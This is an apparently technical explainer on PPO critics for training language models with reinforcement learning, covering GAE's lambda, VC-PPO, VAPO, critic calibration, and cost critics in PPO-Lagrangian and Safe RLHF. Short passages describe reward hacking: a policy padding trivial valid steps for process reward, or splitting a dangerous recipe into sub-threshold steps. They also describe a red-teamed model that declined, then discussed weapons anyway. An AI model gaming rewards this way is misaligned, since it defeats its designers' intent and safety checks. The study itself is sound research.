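$$A_t=\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

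With no discount and a terminal reward $R$, every TD error except the last is just the change in the critic's prediction from one token to the next. The last one is $R-V(s_T)$. At $\lambda=1$ the predictions in between cancel:

$$A_t=\big[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big]+\big[V(s_{t+2})-V(s_{t+1})\big]+\dots+\big[R-V(s_T)\big]=R-V(s_t).$$

The advantage is then the final reward minus the critic's prediction. At $\lambda=0$ only $\delta_t$ remains.

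Suppose the chatbot writes "Mix the bleach with ammonia" and the answer scores 0. If none of the first four words affects the outcome, a correct critic predicts 0.6 up to "with" and 0 after "ammonia". At $\lambda=1$, all five words get an advantage of −0.6, including the four harmless ones. At $\lambda=0$, "ammonia" gets −0.6 and the others get 0. At $\lambda=0.5$, "with" gets −0.3 and "Mix" gets about −0.04.

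The penalty on the harmless words at $\lambda=1$ is noise, not bias, because the answers that continue with "water" cancel it over many samples. A lower $\lambda$ removes the noise, but only if the critic is right. If the critic's prediction stays at 0.6 until the last token, at $\lambda=0$ "ammonia" gets no penalty and the last token gets all of it. Collecting more samples doesn't correct this error.

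### How the final reward fades

Only the last TD error contains the reward, and GAE multiplies it by $\lambda^n$ for a token $n$ steps earlier. The usual default is $\lambda=0.95$. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) calculates that this reduces the weight to about 0.6% for a token 100 steps earlier. At 1,000 steps, the weight is about $5\times10^{-23}$. With $\lambda=0.99$, the weight is 37% at 100 steps but still falls to 0.004% at 1,000.

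The decay affects the critic's own training too. Many programs set its target to the GAE advantage plus its previous prediction, which works out as

$$V^{\text{target}}_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{k-1}V(s_{t+k})+\lambda^{T-t}R.$$

At $\lambda=1$ the target is simply $R$. At $\lambda=0.95$, and far from the end, it is an average of the critic's own predictions for texts about 20 tokens longer. If those predictions are wrong, the critic learns to repeat the error. The outcome can still travel backwards over repeated rounds of fitting, but at roughly 20 tokens a round an 8,000-token answer would need 400 of them, and the policy changes in the meantime. (The figure is rough, because a network also generalises from one text to another.)

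The default $\lambda$ comes from simulated robots and Atari games, according to *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025; CoT is chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer). In those tasks rewards accumulate along the run, so returns are noisy and a low $\lambda$ helps. Rewards don't accumulate this way when an answer gets a single score at the end.

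### Starting the critic as a copy of the reward model

Many teams start the critic as a copy of the reward model, since both networks take in text and output one number. But a reward model is trained to score finished answers, and Yuan and colleagues at ByteDance found that it tends to give lower scores to answers that are less complete. A value function should instead predict the score the finished answer will get.

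If every answer to a prompt ends with a reward of 1, the correct value is 1 at every token, and every advantage should be 0. Suppose the copied critic's predictions instead climb from −1 at the first token to 1 at the last. At $\lambda=1$, the first token then gets an advantage of 2, one in the middle gets 1 and the last gets 0, so training reinforces early tokens whatever they are and late tokens hardly at all. At $\lambda=0.95$, the first token's false advantage shrinks to 0.04 in a 1,000-token answer, but the final reward has almost no weight in that advantage, so the critic's error still dominates.

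Yuan and colleagues found this slope when they plotted advantages against token position. Soon after training began, answers became much shorter and test scores fell. The marking program checked only the final result, so a shorter answer received no extra reward. Yuan and colleagues therefore attribute the collapse to the biased advantages.

### VC-PPO's two repairs

Their method, Value-Calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), appeared in March 2025 and deals with the two problems separately.

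1. Freeze the policy, sample answers from it, and fit the critic to their final rewards until its error levels off.
2. Start reinforcement learning from this pretrained critic.
3. At each update, compute the critic's targets with $\lambda=1$ and the policy's advantages with a lower value, such as 0.95.

The critic and the policy use separate values of $\lambda$ because they tolerate noise differently. The critic can learn from raw outcomes because regression averages noisy targets, whereas noise in the advantages directly slows the policy's learning. Yuan and colleagues also argue that using any critic leaves the policy gradient unbiased. This is true of the prediction that GAE subtracts as a baseline, but when $\lambda<1$ the advantage estimate also includes predictions for later states, which depend on the action. Errors in those predictions do bias the gradient, as Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026)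 point out in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). A correct answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one −1. There was no KL penalty, and the context limit was 8,000 tokens. In the table, pass@1 is the percentage of single attempts that were correct, and pass@32 is the percentage of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 attempts. GRPO has no critic.

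| Method | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 63.0 |
| VC-PPO without the separate $\lambda$ | 29.4 | 66.7 |
| VC-PPO | 41.9 | 76.6 |

The team also varied the actor's $\lambda$ while keeping the critic's at 1. Pass@1 was 34.3 at 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1.0. The last two figures match the bottom two rows of the table, so the run "without the separate $\lambda$" seems to have used 1.0 for both networks. If so, the drop from 41.9 to 29.4 measures the harm from noisy policy updates, not the effect of training a critic on targets that decay.

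The length of critic pretraining also mattered. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, pass@1 was 20.6 with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1 with 100 and 25.1 with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted at 150 steps. They don't report how much results varied between repeated runs, so the difference between 100 and 150 steps could be chance. The critic's error fell quickly at first and then slowly. They think the critic was first finding the right range of values and then learning which tokens help.

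At 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached a pass@1 of 48.8, compared with 38.9 for GRPO. Its pass@32 was 73.3 against GRPO's 70.0, a difference of one problem on a 30-problem exam. On a set of science questions, it scored slightly lower than GRPO (48.8 against 49.4). Its advantage was mostly in mathematics, the subject of most of the training data.

### VAPO's length-adaptive λ

A fixed $\lambda$ treats short and long answers differently. At 0.95 GAE looks about 20 tokens ahead, which is most of a one-line answer and a tiny part of a long proof. VAPO, from an overlapping ByteDance team, sets the policy's value according to the answer's length $l$:

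$$\lambda=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l},\qquad \alpha=0.05.$$

The look-ahead $1/(1-\lambda)$ is then $\alpha l$, or 5% of the answer's length, so $\lambda$ is 0.8 for 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.9975 for 8,000.

Under this rule, the final reward's weight at the first token is about $e^{-1/\alpha}$, whatever the length, which at $\alpha=0.05$ is only two parts in a billion. Early tokens therefore still depend on the critic, which in VAPO has at least learned from the undecayed reward. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives the weight as 0.14 for $\alpha=0.5$ and 0.51 for $\alpha=1.5$. Qi and colleagues chose $\alpha=0.4$, for a weight of about 0.08. In their test, a fixed $\lambda=0.99$ fitted the training problems fastest but then lost accuracy on held-out ones, while $\lambda=1$ avoided that drop but learned more slowly.

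VAPO scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, ten points above the best earlier method without a critic, using the same 32-billion-parameter base model. Yue and colleagues removed its seven changes to PPO one at a time. The score fell from 60 to 11 without critic pretraining, to 33 without the separate $\lambda$, and to 45 without the length-adaptive rule. They attribute the drop without the separate $\lambda$ to the decay of the reward. Removing any one of the other four changes, which concern clipping, token weighting, imitation of correct answers and repeated sampling, lowered the score by between 5 and 14 points. Three repeated runs of the full method peaked at 60 or 61.

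### Predictions that barely change within an answer

Training the critic at $\lambda=1$ stops the reward from fading, but its predictions can still be poor. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a critic this way and plotted its predictions along correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. The predictions for the two groups overlapped until the last few tokens. Near the end of a correct solution, the prediction is already close to the reward, so those tokens get almost no credit. A mistake in the middle of a wrong solution gets no extra penalty.

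These plots don't show whether the critic is wrong. If a model can still recover from a mistake or make a new one until the last line, the correct values also separate late. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, checked this by sampling. They stopped 64 answers at 19 points each, had the policy complete each fragment 128 to 256 times, and recorded the share of completions that were correct. This success rate often jumped from one point to the next while the critic's prediction hardly changed.

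*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), by an overlapping team, tested only whether the critic's prediction moved in the same direction as the chance of success. It did so 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last, about what guessing would achieve. In one solution, the false claim that an equation had a single root cut the chance of success by 0.99, but the critic's prediction rose by 0.04. *OPPO* (2026) cites an older study, VinePPO, as finding that PPO's critic barely outperforms a random baseline on long reasoning.

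Part of the explanation is in the critic's loss. At $\lambda=1$ all $T$ tokens of an answer have the same target $R$. If $v_t$ is the prediction at token $t$ and $\bar v$ the average over the answer, then

$$\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

The second term penalises any variation in the critic's predictions within an answer. With unlimited data this would do no harm, because answers that share a beginning would end differently and the best prediction would still be the mean of their outcomes. In practice a long text almost never recurs, so the critic trains on only one outcome for it. Li and colleagues add that neighbouring states differ by a single token and push the critic's weights in nearly the same direction. They found the same flattening in a small grid game, and it worsened as the grid grew.

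Their remedy is to train the critic at only three points in each answer (30%, 60% and 90% of the way through), plus a fourth near the end of long answers. Compared with ordinary PPO, this raised the average score on seven maths tests from 37.6 to 45.6 for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 48.5 to 50.5 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Using three random points instead gave the smaller model 36.6, no better than ordinary PPO, so the spacing of the points seems to matter as much as their number.

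TPPO changes the form of the prediction instead. When the reward is 0 or 1, the value is the probability of success, and Bayes' rule says how each token $a_t$ should change it:

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})}=\log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)}+\log\frac{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\text{success})}{\Pr(a_t\mid s_t,\text{failure})}.$$

If the chance of success is 0.6 and the next token is three times as common in failures as in successes, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.5 and the chance falls to one third. TPPO's critic outputs one such increment per token and adds them up. TPPO's average maths scores were 7.0 and 8.4 points higher than PPO's on two model sizes. With the policy frozen and both critics trained with the same loss, however, TPPO's critic got directions right 52.7% of the time and the ordinary critic 50.7%. It is surprising that such a small improvement would raise scores by seven or eight points.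 Some of the gain may come from steadier policy updates, which the researchers also observed.

SPPO's critic makes one prediction per prompt, and every token in the answer gets the same advantage, $R-V(\text{prompt})$, so SPPO does not assign credit within the answer. A single value per prompt is easier to learn than a value for each token. Over 200 prompts, the critic's predictions had a correlation of 0.64 with measured success rates. On five maths tests, SPPO averaged 48.1 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, against 44.1 for PPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the averages were 58.1 and 56.4. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) instead proposes using more computation per prediction, with a critic that writes out its reasoning before it gives a value.

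### Plain PPO that worked

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B with standard PPO and none of these repairs. They used $\lambda=1$ for both networks, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and no KL penalty. The model scored 48.1 on AIME 2024, while DeepSeek's comparable model, trained with GRPO, scored 47.0 after ten times as many steps. In a comparison on the same task, $\lambda=0.95$ made the reward rise slowly and fluctuate, and made answer length unstable.

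This result fits the ByteDance diagnosis, because neither of the faults in that diagnosis was present. The critic started from the base model with a random output layer, so it had no bias inherited from a reward model, and at $\lambda=1$ the reward did not decay. The result does contradict the idea that long answers require critic pretraining or two values of $\lambda$. However, Hu and colleagues had unusually favourable conditions. They used 8,192 answers per policy update, which averages out much of the noise of $\lambda=1$, and made 12 critic updates for every policy update. They did not try a lower $\lambda$ for the policy alone, the setting that Yuan and colleagues found best.

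Setting $\lambda=1$ does not guarantee stable training either. Qi and colleagues trained a small model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, and PPO's reward still collapsed at $\lambda=1$. Training became stable when they kept the critic but changed PPO's clipping to limit the absolute change in a token's probability instead of the ratio. Some failures that seem to come from the critic may therefore start in the policy update. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 made training unstable again, until they restricted the critic's predictions to the reward's range of 0 to 1.

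The large gains over PPO also depend on the PPO baseline. VAPO's baseline, which scored 5, used $\lambda=0.95$ and a critic copied from a reward model. When Wang and colleagues retested the methods for the TPPO paper, on models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, plain PPO averaged 34.6 and 37.5 on maths, VAPO 32.0 and 37.6, and SPPO 35.6 and 38.0. The retest does not refute the original result, because its models were smaller than VAPO's and their training answers were limited to 8,192 tokens. But it suggests that much of VAPO's improvement came from replacing the two bad defaults in its baseline.

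How much a critic helps also depends on batch size. In more than 1,200 runs, Wei and colleagues found that it helps less when each update uses more answers. On their control tasks, PPO at $\lambda=1$ scored within 0.004 of PPO with a length-adaptive $\lambda$ at $\alpha=1.5$, on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Return redistribution

Another way to help the critic is to move the reward closer to the actions that earned it. RUDDER, a 2019 algorithm by Arjona-Medina and co-workers, trains a second network $g$ to predict the final return from the sequence so far, and pays out each change in the prediction as a reward:

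$$\tilde r_t=g(s_{t+1})-g(s_t).$$

If $g$ equals the true return once the answer is complete, these rewards add up to $R-g(\text{prompt})$. The policy doesn't affect the prompt, so the best policy stays the same. In the cleaning example, "ammonia" immediately gets −0.6 and "water" immediately gets +0.2. *RREDCoT* (2026) describes the ideal case, in which the expected future reward is zero after every step, so a critic has nothing left to predict.

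The reward assigned to each token also equals the TD error of a correct critic, so redistribution needs the accurate value estimates that PPO's critics failed to provide. If $g$ is as flat as the predictions that Li and colleagues measured, nearly all the reward stays on the last token. If $g$ is wrong in the middle of an answer, redistribution rewards the wrong step. Those errors cancel if training sums the rewards to the end of the answer, but the sum is then $R-g(s_t)$, which is as noisy as using $\lambda=1$.

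Sampling can replace the learned predictor. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes how VinePPO estimates the value of an unfinished answer by generating several continuations and averaging their rewards. VinePPO outperformed PPO on two sets of maths problems, but it needs much more computation. Sampling nine continuations at each of 20 points would add 180 partial answers to every full one. *RREDCoT*, which redistributes rewards between segments of a reasoning chain, warns that sampling at every segment is too slow for training unless the segments are coarse.

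### Rewards for individual steps

A process reward scores each step of the reasoning on its own merits. The scores come from people or from a model trained on step-by-step labels, so they add information that the final outcome does not contain. However, the labels add expense, and the scores introduce another source of error.

Suppose a correct solution earns 1 and each valid step earns 0.1. A model that writes 20 trivially true statements and never solves the problem earns 2. This is reward hacking, in which a policy scores well without doing what the designers wanted. Hu and colleagues reported that complicated reward functions were unnecessary in their preliminary experiments and could leave room for reward hacking. Redistributed rewards avoid this form of it because their total depends only on the outcome. A step-by-step cost can fail in the opposite way, since a policy could keep every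 step below the threshold for harm while the steps together amount to a dangerous recipe.

### Signs of a failing critic

The standard check is explained variance,

$$\mathrm{EV}=1-\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{target}-V)}{\operatorname{Var}(\text{target})}.$$

Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a constant prediction and negative for predictions worse than a constant. In *T1* (2026), a project that trained agents to work in a computer terminal, one set of runs had an explained variance of −39, meaning that the variance of the errors was 40 times that of the rewards. Raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's brought explained variance up to 0.11. The measure becomes erratic when the target hardly varies, as with a rare cost.

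Explained variance can also be high when the critic is poor. Qi and colleagues saw it approach 1 during unstable training because they had measured it against a target with $\lambda=0.99$, which consists largely of the critic's own predictions. It has to be measured against the final reward. Even then, a critic can score well using only the prompt. If the policy solves half the prompts 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, a critic that predicts each prompt's success rate throughout the answer explains 64% of the variance. Li and colleagues therefore also track how much of the variation in predictions occurs within answers. Under PPO, this share fell during training, even as the critic became better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

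| Reading | Sound critic | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance against the final reward | Clearly positive | Near zero or negative |
| Share of prediction variance within answers | Holds steady or grows | Shrinks as training goes on |
| Average advantage at each token position | Close to zero everywhere | High for early tokens and falling along the answer |
| Range of predictions | Within the possible rewards | Values that no answer could earn |
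| Answer length early in training | Changes gradually | Sudden drop, together with test scores |

The plot of advantages by position is the most specific of these, since advantages under a correct critic average zero at every position. A slope that is present from the first updates suggests that the critic was badly initialised. Answer length needs no extra computation, but it changes only after the policy has changed, and it can fall for good reasons, such as when a model stops repeating itself.

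If the readings are bad, the remedies include a longer warm-up, a higher critic learning rate and better training data. *EasyPPO* (2026) keeps answers that hit the length limit in the critic's data even when the policy update leaves them out, and gives less weight to prompts whose rewards are very noisy. On coding, maths and search tasks, its best scores showed relative gains of 2% to 15% over PPO's.

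Sampling continuations is the most direct way to test a critic, but also the most demanding. The evaluation in the TPPO paper used 5.9 million continuations to test the critic on about 5,100 answers. During ordinary training, checking a few dozen answers is more realistic, and it is enough to reveal predictions that stay flat while the chance of success falls sharply.

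## Training a critic for each constraint

A cost critic predicts future cost, just as an ordinary critic predicts future reward. PPO-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and an adaptive multiplier to PPO. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that this change needs little new code. With a language model, however, each cost critic is another large network to train, and it has to learn from violations that become rarer as the policy improves.

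### PPO-Lagrangian step by step

In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested PPO-Lagrangian on simulated robots. The version in OmniSafe repeats these steps:

1. Run the policy and record the reward and cost of every step.
2. Update $\mu$ from the average cost per episode.
3. Apply GAE twice, using the reward critic to estimate $A_r$ and the cost critic to estimate $A_c$.
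4. Combine the two into a single advantage, $A=(A_r-\mu A_c)/(1+\mu)$.
5. Improve the policy with PPO's clipped objective, using $A$ as the advantage.
6. Fit the reward critic to the observed rewards and the cost critic to the observed costs.

Suppose the robot from the first section picks its two routes equally often and hits the cabinet on one in ten straight crossings. At the starting tile, the critics predict a reward of 9 and a cost of 0.05. A straight run has $A_r=1$, and $A_c$ is −0.05 if the robot avoids the cabinet and 0.95 if it doesn't. With $\mu=20$, the combined advantages are about 0.10 and −0.86 respectively. They average zero over nine runs that avoid the cabinet and one that hits it, so the two routes are equally good at this multiplier.

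Without the division, those advantages would be 2 and −18, although the reward advantages alone are 1 and −1. A large multiplier would therefore make the policy updates large. PPO's clipping doesn't prevent this on the first step of each batch, when the probability ratio is still 1. Dividing by $1+\mu$, as Stooke and colleagues did, makes the weights on reward and cost add up to 1. The division has no effect if the program later rescales the combined advantages to a fixed variance, as many PPO programs do.

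The budget affects training only through step 2. *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also subtracts the budget from the cost at each step. In episodes of fixed length, this does not change the cost advantage, because an accurate critic's predictions fall by the same amount as the cost returns. The paper states, however, that the subtraction makes the advantage positive when the policy is over budget.

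When there are several constraints, each usually has its own cost advantage and multiplier. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns logical rules about sequences of events into costs. It subtracts $\mu_kA_c^{(k)}$ for every rule $k$ and updates each multiplier based on how far that rule's cost exceeds its limit.

On the 18 Safety Gym tasks, Ray and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian ended with far less excess cost than CPO but earned only 24% of unconstrained PPO's return. Its cost per step over all of training was about a quarter of PPO's, including both costs within the budget and early violations.

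### Safe RLHF's two sets of labels

Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University applied this design to language models in *Safe RLHF* (safe reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2023). Earlier projects had often asked people for one overall preference between two answers. If a user asks how to commit a crime, the more complete answer is also the more dangerous one, so an annotator giving a single preference has to decide whether completeness or safety matters more.

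Dai and colleagues had annotators label each answer as safe or harmful, where an answer was safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The annotators then compared pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Agreement between annotators was 69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety, compared with 62% for a single overall preference.

The helpfulness comparisons trained an ordinary reward model. The harm labels and comparisons trained a cost model $C$ by minimising the average over pairs of

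$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y^+)-C(y^-)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s^+C(y^+)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s^-C(y^-)\big).$$

Here $y^+$ is the more harmful answer of the pair, $y^-$ is the less harmful one and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The labels $s^+$ and $s^-$ are 1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one, so both answers in a pair can have the same label.

The first term ranks the answers, but it depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 2 for a harmful answer and −1 for a safe one give the same comparison loss as scores of 5 and 2, so with this term alone, a limit of 0 on the score would be meaningless. The other two terms fix the zero point. They add up to 0.44 for the first pair of scores and 2.13 for the second, because the second pair puts the safe answer on the harmful side of zero. When the team used an ordinary safety classifier's output as the cost instead, harmlessness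 improved much less, which suggests that the comparisons also matter.

### From a limit on every answer to an average

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to every prompt to have a cost of at most 0, but they judged this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two. A negative limit leaves a safety margin, but it does not by itself determine what share of answers are harmful. If every harmless answer had a cost of −5 and every harmful one +5, a limit of 0 would allow half the answers to be harmful, and a limit of −3 would allow 20%.

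Both the reward and the cost arrive at the last token. The KL charge arrives at every token, and Dai and colleagues split it equally, subtracting half from the reward and adding half to the cost. With $k_t$ for the log-probability difference from the reference policy at token $t$, the combined signal is

$$\frac{\big(r_t-\tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t\big)-\mu\big(c_t+\tfrac{\beta}{2}k_t\big)}{1+\mu}=\frac{r_t-\mu c_t}{1+\mu}-\frac{\beta}{2}k_t.$$

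The KL penalty therefore has the same weight whatever the value of the multiplier $\mu$. If all of the penalty were in the reward, raising $\mu$ from 0 to 9 would cut its weight to a tenth, and it would limit the policy's drift least when the policy was breaking the constraint.

The paper's loss function clips the reward and cost terms separately and then reverses the sign of the cost term, which also reverses the effect of the clipping. Once the probability of a costly token has fallen below the clipping range, the loss keeps pushing it down. If the probability has risen above the range, the gradient is zero, so the loss doesn't correct it. OmniSafe avoids this flaw by combining the reward and cost advantages before clipping.

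A moving average of the cost model's scores, $\bar C$, drives the multiplier:

$$\log\mu\leftarrow\log\mu+\alpha\,\mu\,(\bar C-d).$$

The moving average smooths out differences between batches but causes the delay described earlier. Updating the logarithm keeps $\mu$ positive, but each step in the logarithm is proportional to $\mu$, so a small multiplier grows slowly. With $\alpha=0.04$, the value in the last two rounds, and an average cost 2 above budget, $\mu$ takes about seven updates to double from 1 and about 625 to double from 0.01. A policy that becomes harmful after a long safe period would therefore face almost no penalty at first.

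### What the three rounds achieved

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, which gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their evaluation prompts, according to human annotators. After three rounds of training, this fell to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model as much more helpful than the original, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything.

The data, the models and the budget changed as well as the multiplier. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the model by hand (red-teaming) and added prompts that exposed its weaknesses. In one attack, the first-round model declined to name an ideal murder weapon but then discussed which weapons would work best. Each round also used newly labelled answers and newly trained reward and cost models, and the budget was stricter after the first round. Dai and colleagues report no three-round run with the same data and a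 fixed penalty, so the drop to 2.45% measures the effect of the whole procedure, not of the multiplier alone.

A narrower experiment supports labelling helpfulness and harmlessness separately. When the team trained on a single overall preference between each pair of first-round answers, helpfulness rose notably, but harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF.

*Safe RLHF* also compared its adaptive multiplier with seven fixed weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against those of Alpaca-7B. The two lowest and three highest weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, while weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the adaptive multiplier. The search was coarse, with no weights between 2 and 5. The comparison also included only weights on the whole cost, not a penalty only on cost above the limit, which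 later did better in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*.

The cost model may also have limited progress. It classified 96% of test answers correctly in the first round, but only 85% and 86% in the next two. Although its test data contained far more harmful answers than the final model produced, an error rate of about 14% is still high when only 2% of answers are harmful.

### What later versions changed

Later methods for text, such as rectified policy optimisation and *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, kept the separate reward and cost models but changed how training used them.

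In *Safe RLHF-V*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025) extended the design to models that take images as well as text. Annotators often focused on different parts of an image and disagreed about whether an answer was safe, so the new labels graded harm as minor, moderate or severe. Ordinary multiplier updates sometimes made the model collapse, so the team added a cap on $\mu$. During training, $\mu$ rose quickly to the cap, stayed there for a while, oscillated and finally fell to zero as the policy came within budget.

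Ji and colleagues report average gains of 34.2% in safety and 34.3% in helpfulness. The three models they trained beat their starting versions in 58% to 69% of safety comparisons and 63% to 77% of helpfulness comparisons, on their own test set with GPT-4o as the judge. When one of these models was trained with PPO for safety alone, it won 96% of the safety comparisons. A constrained method should give a less extreme result, because its objective doesn't reward reducing harm further once the policy is within budget.

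Harm was also harder to learn than helpfulness. With 5,000 labelled pairs, the reward model ranked 82.2% of test pairs correctly and the cost model only 54.5%, barely better than guessing. The cost model reached 76.6% with 10,000 pairs and 80.4% with 30,000. A cost critic trained on the 5,000-pair model's scores would have learned mostly noise.

### The memory for a second critic

Adding one constraint to ordinary PPO for a language model raises the number of networks held in memory from four to six. In a common training set-up, each trained weight takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for the two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen weight takes 2 bytes. Safe RLHF's reward and cost models were as large as its policy. If the critics are that size too, training a policy with 7 billion weights takes the following amounts of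 memory.

| Network | State | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Trained | 112 GB |
| Reference policy | Frozen | 14 GB |
| Reward model | Frozen | 14 GB |
| Reward critic | Trained | 112 GB |
| Cost model | Frozen | 14 GB |
| Cost critic | Trained | 112 GB |
| Total | | 378 GB |

Without the last two networks, the total is 252 GB, so one constraint adds 50%. Three constraints, each with its own cost model and critic, would bring the total to 630 GB. These figures exclude the working memory for processing text, which grows with the length of the answers.

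In robotics, the same design takes almost no extra memory. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) trained driving policies using critics with two layers of 64 units. Such a critic has about 21,000 weights with the 259 inputs of the paper's main simulator, and needs about a third of a megabyte.

### How little a batch reveals about rare harm

A cost critic also needs examples of harm. If 1% of answers are harmful, a batch of 512 contains about five harmful answers. The standard error of the measured rate is

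$$\sqrt{0.01\times0.99/512}\approx0.0044,$$

or 0.44 percentage points, so a measured rate anywhere between about 0.1% and 1.9% would be unsurprising. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 points would take 9,900 answers, or 19 batches, and the policy changes while the program collects them.

Successful training makes the estimate harder still. When the true rate is 0.1%, 60% of batches contain no harmful answer at all.

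While the multiplier depends only on the average rate, the critic has to learn which prompts and unfinished answers lead to harm, and five examples can cover very few of them.

### When the critic predicts no harm

Suppose the policy gives harmful answers to only 2% of prompts, and does so half the time on those prompts. A critic that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of 0.01. One that always predicts the true average of 1% has an error of 0.0099, and one that predicts 50% on the risky prompts and zero on the rest has an error of 0.005. All three errors look small, and a few harmful answers per batch may not be enough to move the critic away from zero.

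The damage from a cost critic stuck at zero depends on the GAE parameter $\lambda$. At $\lambda=1$, every token of a harmful answer gets a cost advantage of 1, and every token of a harmless answer gets 0. The policy gradient is still correct on average, and zero is a reasonable baseline for a rare cost. At $\lambda=0.95$, the cost advantage shrinks towards the start of the answer, as the advantage from a terminal reward does. In a dangerous recipe of 1,000 tokens, the decision to comply comes in the first sentence and gets almost no penalty. Training then discourages the last few dozen tokens, so the policy may learn to end the recipe differently instead of refusing.

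Meanwhile the measured cost stays above budget and $\mu$ keeps rising. At $\mu=9$, the reward advantage has a tenth of the total weight and the cost advantage has the rest. The cost advantage is close to zero for nearly every token, so the policy learns its task slowly without becoming much safer. Some programs also rescale the cost advantages in each batch to a fixed variance. In a batch without violations, those advantages consist entirely of critic error, and rescaling makes the error as large as a real signal.

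The failure is worse if the multiplier $\mu$ is updated from the critic's prediction. If the critic predicts no harm, $\mu$ can fall to zero, and violations then no longer affect training. Keswani and colleagues make this objection to an earlier method, WCSAC, whose penalty stays too weak if its critic underestimates the risk early in training. They update the multiplier from the costs of recent episodes, as OmniSafe does.

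### Oversampling and graded costs

One remedy is to train on more of the risky prompts. If they make up 20% of each batch instead of 2%, the policy in the example gives about 51 harmful answers per batch. The critic can learn from these without reweighting, because the correct prediction for a prompt does not depend on how often the prompt appears. The multiplier does need a correction, because the raw rate of harm is now 10%. Weighting each risky answer by 0.1 and each other answer by 1.225 recovers the true rate of 1%, with a standard error of only 0.10 percentage points. The policy update needs the same weights if the limit is to apply to the original mix of prompts.

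This works only if someone can tell in advance which prompts are risky. Dai and colleagues had to keep looking for new risky prompts because their model soon handled most of the original safety prompts well. They adjusted the mix of prompts in every round but did not test its effect separately.

A graded cost lets the critic learn from every answer. The Safe RLHF cost model scores a refusal differently from a borderline answer, even if both count as safe. If the cost critic were trained on these scores while an indicator of harm set the multiplier, the budget would still be a limit on the rate of harmful answers. The scores and the indicator would have to agree well enough that lowering the score also lowers the rate. In control tasks, designers can add costs for near misses by hand, while *AutoCost* (2023) evolves an additional cost, aiming for zero violations.

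### Distributional and pessimistic critics

A distributional critic predicts a range of costs, which gives the policy a stronger signal about rare harm. Keswani and colleagues used one to limit the cost of the worst runs, and varied the share of outcomes that counted from the worst 20% to all of them. Smaller shares gave lower average costs and competitive rewards, whereas training on the mean of all outcomes often left the cost close to the limit or above it.

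Their driving test was harder. The limit was an average cost of 0.1 per episode, which meant almost no collisions. None of the methods met it, although theirs settled at a lower cost than the others. They also found that the noisy training procedure that helped their reward critics made the cost critic's predictions unstable, so they used it only for the reward critics.

A pessimistic critic uses the highest prediction from several cost predictors. This helps in unfamiliar situations, where the predictors tend to disagree, but for a 7-billion-parameter language model, each additional full-sized predictor would need another 112 GB of memory. Neither this approach nor using the worst 5% of a predicted cost range provides information about violations that have not happened. If every predictor has been trained only on zero costs, both approaches may give an estimate of zero.

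### Warning signals before a collision

In many driving simulators, the cost is zero until the moment of a collision. Tetteh and Fleming tested whether CLIP, a vision-language model that measures how well an image matches a text description, could give an earlier warning. They kept its weights frozen. They gave a small bonus reward for images that matched descriptions of good driving, and used the average match with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" in the multiplier update.

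The measure of safety was the share of catastrophic episodes, those whose cost was more than four times the budget of 25. In the hardest of three MetaDrive settings, with the densest traffic and the largest map, the share fell from 31.6% with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian to 19.4% with the new policies. In the easiest setting it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, and in the middle one there was no detectable change. The improvement in the hardest setting is uncertain, because two sets of identically configured runs differed there by about 8 points. More of the new policies' episodes also had no cost and little reward, which suggests that some cars were avoiding collisions by barely driving.

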